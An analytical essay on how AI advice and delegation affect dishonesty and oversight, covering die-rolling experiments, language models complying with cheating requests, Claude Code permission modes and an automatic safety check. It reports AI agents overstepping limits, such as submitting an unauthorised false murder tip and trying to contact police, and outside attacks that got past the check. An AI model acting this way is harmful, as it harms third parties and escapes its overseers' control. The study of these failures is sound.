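In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues had 1,817 people roll a die in private. A reported one was worth £0.50 and a reported six £3, but the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of participants, so claiming a six instead of a one was worth 25 pence on average. The sums are small, but the researchers cite evidence that people who lie in this task are also more likely to dodge fares and skip work without a reason.

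One group received no advice. Everyone else read a short text that urged them either to report honestly or to lie. Human volunteers wrote half of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained on similar human advice, wrote the other half. One of GPT-J's texts encouraging lying included the words "no one will know the difference and you'll earn more money". Some participants knew whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and others knew only that the two were equally likely.

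The table gives the results for participants who did not know the source.

| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Be honest, from a human | 3.92 | 19% |
| Lie, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Lie, from a human | 4.58 | 39% |
| (Expected if everyone told the truth) | 3.50 | 17% |

People lied a little even without advice. Their average report was 3.98, which is what we would expect if about a fifth of them reported a six whatever they rolled and the rest were honest. After GPT-J's advice to lie, the same calculation gives 44 percent. But if all the liars had reported a six, 53 percent of the reports would have been sixes, and only 32 percent were. Many people must therefore have told smaller lies, such as turning a two into a five, so the share willing to lie was probably above 44 percent.

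GPT-J's dishonest advice raised the average reported roll from 3.98 to 4.59. The highest possible average was 6, so the pass-through was 0.30. Human advice to lie was equally effective. Honest advice could have lowered the average to 3.5. GPT-J's honest advice didn't lower it at all, so its pass-through was about zero, compared with 0.13 for honest advice from humans.

On these estimates, people ignored the good advice and accepted some of the bad, so their judgment filtered in the wrong direction. If right advice has no effect, the model in the invented example of the million people does harm on the one question in twenty that it gets wrong and doesn't help on the other nineteen.

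There is strong evidence that bad advice influenced participants, but weaker evidence that good advice failed to reduce lying. There was little lying to prevent, so a modest reduction would have been hard to detect. Even with all four groups that read honest advice combined, the researchers' regression is consistent with a pass-through of up to about 0.5, which is higher than the figure for bad advice.

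Some of the honest advice was also poor. Two people had checked that each text made sense, yet one of GPT-J's texts told participants to make sure both dice showed the same number. Another advised them to be honest and then get as high a number as possible. A modern chatbot would probably argue better. In the experiment with canvassers, Claude persuaded people to give part of a bonus to charity, so good advice can sometimes overcome self-interest.

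Knowing that an AI had written the advice to lie made almost no difference: the average reported roll was 4.61 among people who knew and 4.59 among those who did not. People did not apply even a uniform discount to the AI's advice, as they did in the workplace experiments, where they followed an AI supervisor less than a human one. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI, which many governments want, would therefore not have reduced the lying here. Without a label, 401 of 803 people guessed the source correctly, about what chance would produce.

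### Advice as an excuse

Leib and colleagues suggest that people used the dishonest advice to justify a lie they were already tempted to tell. Those who read it rated overreporting as more justifiable than people without advice did (41 versus 29 on a scale from 0 to 100), and as more common. People were most willing to accept advice that suited them, as they were with the chatbots that took the user's side in a quarrel.

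But participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been defending what they had just done. Their feelings of guilt also don't fully fit the explanation. An excuse should reduce guilt, but people who had read advice to lie felt slightly guiltier than people who had read nothing, perhaps because more of them had lied. Those who had read honest advice felt the least guilty, even though their reports were no more honest on average.

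In these groups, the researchers had paid the human advisers to promote either honesty or lying. In additional groups, each adviser earned the same amount as the person who read the advice. Nobody told these advisers to encourage lying, but 16 of the 20 human texts used did so, as did 11 of 20 from a version of GPT-J trained on such advice. GPT-J's texts raised the average report to 4.56 among people who knew the source and to 4.25 among those who did not, though the smaller rise could be due to chance (p = 0.066). This is closer to the kind of error that the argument from scale is about, because the model learned to give bad advice from human writing without anyone asking for it.

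In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether bad advice excuses people who act on it when others judge them. Instead of rolling a die, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset program. They chose after reading selfish advice, generous advice or none. Then 633 Americans decided how much to punish a person for each combination of advice and behavior. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person being punished.

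Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 points if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.12 if the person had ignored generous advice. Punishment after selfish advice was about the same whether the adviser was an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35), although participants held the AI slightly less responsible for the choice.

Bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which makes it a weak excuse. But friends and employers are supposed to restrain people whose judgment has failed, and this experiment suggests that they go easier on someone who was badly advised. If a model gives the same bad advice to a million people, all of them have the same excuse. However, the extra punishment for ignoring generous advice may give good advice some influence that it lacked in the die-rolling experiments.

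Oddly, people who chose generously after selfish advice received slightly more punishment than people who chose generously without advice (about 2.2 points against 1.9), even though rejecting selfish advice is what a human filter is supposed to do. Some participants may have disliked seeing anyone ignore advice. Participants also judged ten combinations in a row without reading the advice itself, and they could punish only the person who chose, not the adviser. An employer who could read the chatbot's answer might react differently.

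### Rules, examples and goals

In the advice experiment, people who accepted the bad advice still had to lie themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people can have a machine lie for them.

They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting ten sixes earned an extra 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a simple computer program to do it in one of three ways:

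- With *explicit rules*, they entered the number to report for each possible roll. Someone who wanted to cheat had to state, for example, that the program should report a one as a six.
- With *training examples*, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, another contained occasional lies, and the last reported a six every time.
- With a *general goal*, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

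A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional, and about half of those who could delegate did. Their instructions were about as honest as those of people who had to delegate.

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| A program with training examples | About 50% |
| A program with a general goal | About 15% |

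Delegation creates *moral distance*, a separation between a person and a wrong act carried out for them. Even with explicit rules, participants could cheat by writing one rule instead of reporting a false number ten times, and honesty fell by 20 points, which the researchers had not expected. With a dial, participants didn't have to describe the lie at all. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly to keep seeing themselves as honest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lying to the machine and avoid thinking about it.

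People also use other people this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which participants chose a human agent to divide money on their behalf. They tended to choose agents who would give away the least, and donations fell.

Moral distance does not always make people behave worse. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment found, as its title indicates, that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a different game. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated 41 percent of their decisions to a language model when the other player couldn't tell. Payoffs for both sides were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. Delegation may be more dangerous when people can earn more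 by lying and the machine will lie for them.

The 15 percent figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who chose at random among the three sets of examples. Someone might also have moved the dial one notch from "accuracy" without realizing that this meant false reports. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured how much the reports were inflated and when they relabeled the ends of the dial, but careless choices would have inflated the reports too.

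The researchers suggest that vague instructions ease people's consciences. This is plausible, but they inferred it from participants' behavior. When they asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, they found no clear evidence for it.

But the program reports false numbers whether the person who set the dial was dishonest or merely careless, so the difference matters little to anyone harmed by those reports. People who write their own reports, by contrast, have to look at each number and can notice that it is false.

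### Requests that an agent could refuse

Unlike a simple program, a human agent can object to an instruction. To compare people with language models, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions in plain English for both a human and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that under explicit rules. Participants did not ask the machine to cheat more often than they asked the human to.

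The researchers gave these instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. In a similar experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, 35 percent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. They could ask an agent to report less than they had earned.

Human and machine agents both overwhelmingly obeyed requests to report the dice honestly. Other requests were for full cheating, which meant reporting only sixes in the dice task or no income in the tax task. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of these requests across the two tasks, while machine agents carried out about 95 percent in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task.

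The human agents are the clearest example of selective rejection in the experiments so far. They accepted nearly all the good instructions and refused most of the bad ones, even though refusing cost them money. The people in the advice experiment may have been less selective because they would have kept the profit from the lie, whereas the agents were lying mainly to enrich a stranger. If so, people judge a proposal better when someone else would get most of the profit. The bad instructions were also blatant, and the agents might not have caught subtler ones as often.

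When a machine replaces the human agent, this filter mostly disappears. Of the 390 instructions for machines in the dice task, 55 asked for full cheating, or about 140 in every 1,000. Human agents would carry out 56 of those 140 requests at a compliance rate of 40 percent, the upper end of their range. Machines, at 95 percent, would carry out 133, so the same requests would produce more than twice as many lies.

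The total could also grow because machines are cheaper and easier to find than human assistants, so people will delegate more often. In the tax task, participants also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 percent.

Identical copies of a model make this worse, because a tendency to help people cheat is also a correlated error. A manager who wants to falsify an expense claim may have to ask several human assistants, and any of them could refuse or report him. If one copy of a model helps him, asking another gives him no reason to reconsider.

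### What warnings to the machine changed

Companies can try to make a model refuse requests to cheat by instructing it to. In January 2025, Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on the requests for full cheating. Without a warning, Llama obeyed 79 percent of the requests in the dice task, and the other three models each obeyed 98 percent.

The researchers then added one of three warnings (often called guardrails). The mildest reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt (background instructions that a company can write for a model) or at the end of the user's message.

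Warnings reduced cheating overall, largely because GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any warning. The other three models still obeyed most requests to cheat unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. The models were more cautious about taxes. Most warnings in the user's message led all of them except Llama to report honestly, but a specific warning in the system prompt had no reliable effect.

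The most effective method, prohibiting the specific kind of cheating, is awkward to use. People who want to cheat won't add a prohibition to their own request. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to predict what users will try to cheat on and write a prohibition for each case. A general appeal to honesty would be much easier to apply, but it worked less well.

All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But among these four, the oldest, GPT-4, responded best to the warnings. Köbis and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained the newer models more heavily to please users.

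### Where the dishonest aim came from

Advice and delegation produced very different results, but the numbers can't be compared directly. Leib and colleagues measured the average report, while Köbis and colleagues counted the people who asked for any cheating. Lying was also much more common when people rolled in private, even without advice or delegation.

Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Bad advice produced only about 30 percent of the change it could have made, so having to tell the lie themselves still restrained people. When people only had to set a goal, few chose the honest setting. No adviser had suggested lying, so the way they gave instructions was enough to produce dishonesty.

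The larger difference is that the text recommended the lie in the advice experiment, while in the delegation experiments the dishonesty began with a person who wanted the extra money, and the machine complied. The delegation experiments therefore show that people who want to cheat can use an AI to do it, and that the AI is less likely than a human to stop them. They don't measure how often a model makes a moral mistake nobody asked for, or how much harm such mistakes do.

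The program with the dial changed randomly chosen reports until the total reached the value set on the dial, between 35 and 60. It had no moral tendencies. A language model given a general goal has to work out how to reach it, and may choose a dishonest method that the user never considered.

Köbis and colleagues mention real cases that come closer to this. A rental-pricing program that its seller advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" fixed prices illegally. Ride-hailing algorithms meant to maximize profit urged drivers to move to create artificial price surges. A landlord who asks a pricing program for higher rents may never consider whether to fix prices, so he has no chance to refuse on moral grounds.

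The experiments also didn't let people approve or reject the reports before they took effect, though some AI agents ask for approval. Such a check might have caught some of the careless dial settings, but people who wanted the false reports would presumably have approved them.

After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 percent of participants in the experiments with language models said they would prefer to do a similar task themselves in the future. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that people always have that option, perhaps as the default. But reporting ten die rolls takes hardly any time, and the preference may not hold when doing the task oneself means a day of paperwork.

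## Agents that act without a human decision at each step

Programmers already delegate hours of work at a time to AI. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads and edits files on a programmer's computer, runs commands, and continues until it has finished or needs help. Coding agents make a good test case because researchers can use the software's records to count how often people approve, refuse or interrupt. But the mistakes these agents make are mostly technical, and someone who would notice a destructive command might not notice an unfair one.

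### From approving each action to approving none

Users of Claude Code can choose how much it does without asking them. The table shows four of the settings described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Setting | What Claude does without asking | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Whether to allow most edits, commands and uses of the network |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Whether to allow other commands |
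| Auto | Almost everything, unless a second AI model blocks it | What to ask for, what to forbid and when to interrupt |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no second model checking | What to ask for, what to forbid and when to interrupt |

Manual approval was Claude Code's default setting until August 2026, but many people used it less as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

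Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic infers that experienced users monitor Claude instead of approving its actions, and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but as the company acknowledges, they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Whether they interrupt often enough depends on how often Claude needs stopping, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

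Many people also approve actions in bulk. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to bypassing the checks (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 14 it became the default on several plans for individuals and teams. By December, recent versions of Claude Code also started in auto mode on other plans, unless someone had changed the setting. Users now usually have to opt in to approving each action, so the February figures probably understate how much work goes ahead without manual approval.

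Anthropic also estimated how often people were involved in the actions of agents that customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, but this is an upper bound because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, where a person would have more steps to check.

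### What 97 percent approval means

Users approve 97 percent of the actions for which Claude Code requests approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93 percent in March, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve the other 99.9 percent. Actual users refuse thirty in a thousand, and those refusals could include every dangerous request or none. The high uptake of advice in the British trial was ambiguous for the same reason.

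Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. A plan is easier to understand than a command and gives people more to disagree with, but they may reject a sound plan because they want something different.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people would catch a dangerous request. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

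The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of them. Testers refused about 17 percent of those that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this decline from automation bias, and it is the best evidence that many users approve commands out of habit.

Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers caught only six of those, so 110 would still have gone through.

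The testers were somewhat selective, since they refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3 percent of ordinary requests. The automatic check was far more selective. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

The comparison may underrate human reviewers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would not have destroyed anything of theirs. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. The study also tested the check on dangerous commands, which Anthropic had designed it to block.

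Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious damage.

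The company is describing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, since people get more done when they don't have to approve each action. But it also reported that in the March tests, the automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called this "the honest number" and said auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Apollo Research, an outside company, later wrote attacks meant to get past the check. The check missed 12 percent of them before improvements and 7 percent afterwards.

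This evidence makes it likely that the automatic check catches more dangerous commands than a typical user does, but it doesn't show that the check catches more than an attentive user would.

### Who makes the larger decisions

People might leave small decisions, such as approving a command, to the agent and keep the important ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as done, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

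A count like this can credit a user with a decision that the agent talked them into. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice program for farms and recommend whether to expand it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives the details. The analysts faced four choices of method, including how to measure productivity and whether to count all the farms in a cooperative or only those enrolled in the program. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favor one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence contradicted it.

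In 86 percent of cases, the analysts chose the option the agent favored, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Calculated as in the trolley experiments, the average pass-through was 0.72, almost twice the 0.38 for ChatGPT's advice about pushing the stranger. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60 percent of the time when it argued for the other option and 6 percent when it agreed with them.

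Afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts justified at least one choice with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent credited the agent. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. As with the trolley problem, people may have adopted the machine's view without realizing it, though some may have known where the arguments came from and not thought it worth mentioning.

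TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that the agents had instructions to push and that every option was defensible, so following a good argument didn't mean giving up one's judgment. This is right, so the trial can't show whether the analysts would have rejected a bad option. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was also smaller. Fifty-four percent of the analysts recommended expansion when the agent favored it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favored the alternative. The overall effect on recommendations was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069).

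Still, an expert who has no strong reason to prefer either option will probably go along with the agent. If the options differ morally and the expert hasn't noticed, the agent's preference may determine which one is chosen.

### When a value judgment becomes an act

Suppose a housing charity asks an agent to tidy its waiting list and put active applicants first. The agent treats anyone who hasn't answered two emails as inactive and moves them to the bottom, so people without reliable internet access lose their places. Its judgment about who deserves priority takes effect at once. If a chatbot had recommended the same rule, a caseworker would have had to apply it, and might have thought of the applicants who rarely see their email.

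If a thousand charities use the same model, many of its copies may choose the same rule for ranking applicants. A family on three waiting lists could then drop to the bottom of all three, whereas three caseworkers might well have ranked it differently from one another. Each charity would see only its own list, where nothing would look wrong.

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions might not help much, because the person only has to let them happen rather than act on advice themselves. In the invented example of the million people, human judgment prevented 500,000 of the 800,000 extra wrong acts that the AI would have caused by acting alone. If approvers caught moral errors at the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, they would prevent about 109,000. Nobody has measured the rate for moral errors, and it could be higher or lower.

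O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discusses a case in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police during tests after someone asked them to do something possibly illegal. O'Reilly believed this had happened only in research. When an adviser wrongly suspects a crime and recommends calling the police, the user can explain the misunderstanding, but an agent that can send email may report an innocent person before anyone has a chance to explain.

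People may also find out late, or never, what an agent has done. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so most users can soon see the result. But by January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer she interviewed left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

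People outside the conversation may learn of an agent's error much later. In 2026, agents from more than one company took actions on real websites that nobody had authorized, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude sent it on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching investigators.

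### Which filters would catch a moral error

Human judgment still enters agentic work through the instructions. The charity could have told the agent not to penalize people for missing emails, but only if someone had thought of it. Under the categories in Anthropic's study, putting active applicants first is a planning decision and defining "active" is an execution decision. Claude makes about 80 percent of execution decisions, so a moral choice can easily be left to it as a technical detail.

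A plan is probably the best place to catch the error, if it includes the rule. Someone who reads "move applicants who missed two emails to the bottom" can see who might suffer, and users reject plans far more often than commands. But the agent may also give a sensible-sounding reason for the rule, and the analysts in the trial usually accepted such reasons.

Limits set beforehand can work even if nobody has foreseen the particular mistake. Vorwerck describes two customers who use auto mode for most of their work but insist on approving messages to other people. Another switches to manual checks for changes to the systems his company runs on. A rule about messages covers actions that affect someone other than the user, and many moral errors cause harm through such actions. The charity could likewise require a caseworker to approve any change in an applicant's position, though a caseworker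 who had to approve hundreds of changes might soon stop reading them.

The automatic check would probably let the new waiting list through. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, leaking secrets, weakening security and interfering with shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. This enforces one important moral norm by stopping an agent from doing things to people's property without their consent. But the charity asked for a new order, and reordering the list doesn't destroy or leak anything. The check compares the action with what the user wanted, while the new order harms the applicants.

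People can interrupt an agent only if they are watching and recognize the problem. When Anthropic grouped users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five reasons it lists is a moral objection, though the list is incomplete and moral objections are bound to be rare in programming. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because programmers can run tests to see whether the code works, but no such test would reveal that a waiting list is unfair.

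An agent can also stop itself to ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code does so more often than users interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of the cases where it stopped, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in 11 percent. If the agent had asked the charity what "active" should mean, a caseworker could have decided. But a model asks only when it detects uncertainty, and one that has learned to treat silence as lack of interest may not detect any in the word "active".

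Models can also refuse requests, which mainly protects against users with bad aims. In the die-rolling experiments, the models refused far fewer requests to cheat than people did. Refusals protect less against the model's own moral errors, because the same weights that produced the error would have to produce the refusal. A separate model could be more independent. The automatic check doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But in March the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as the agent and may make some of the same errors.

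If every other filter fails, people may still be able to reverse the act. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, and the charity could restore its old list in seconds, but it could not so easily take back a flat it had already given to someone else. Agents have an advantage over advisers here because their acts often leave records. The Philadelphia police found the false tip in the website's files after Anthropic told them about it. A company that discovers a moral error in its model's advice usually can't find out who acted on it, but once someone noticed that the rule was unfair, the charity could look up every applicant the agent had moved.
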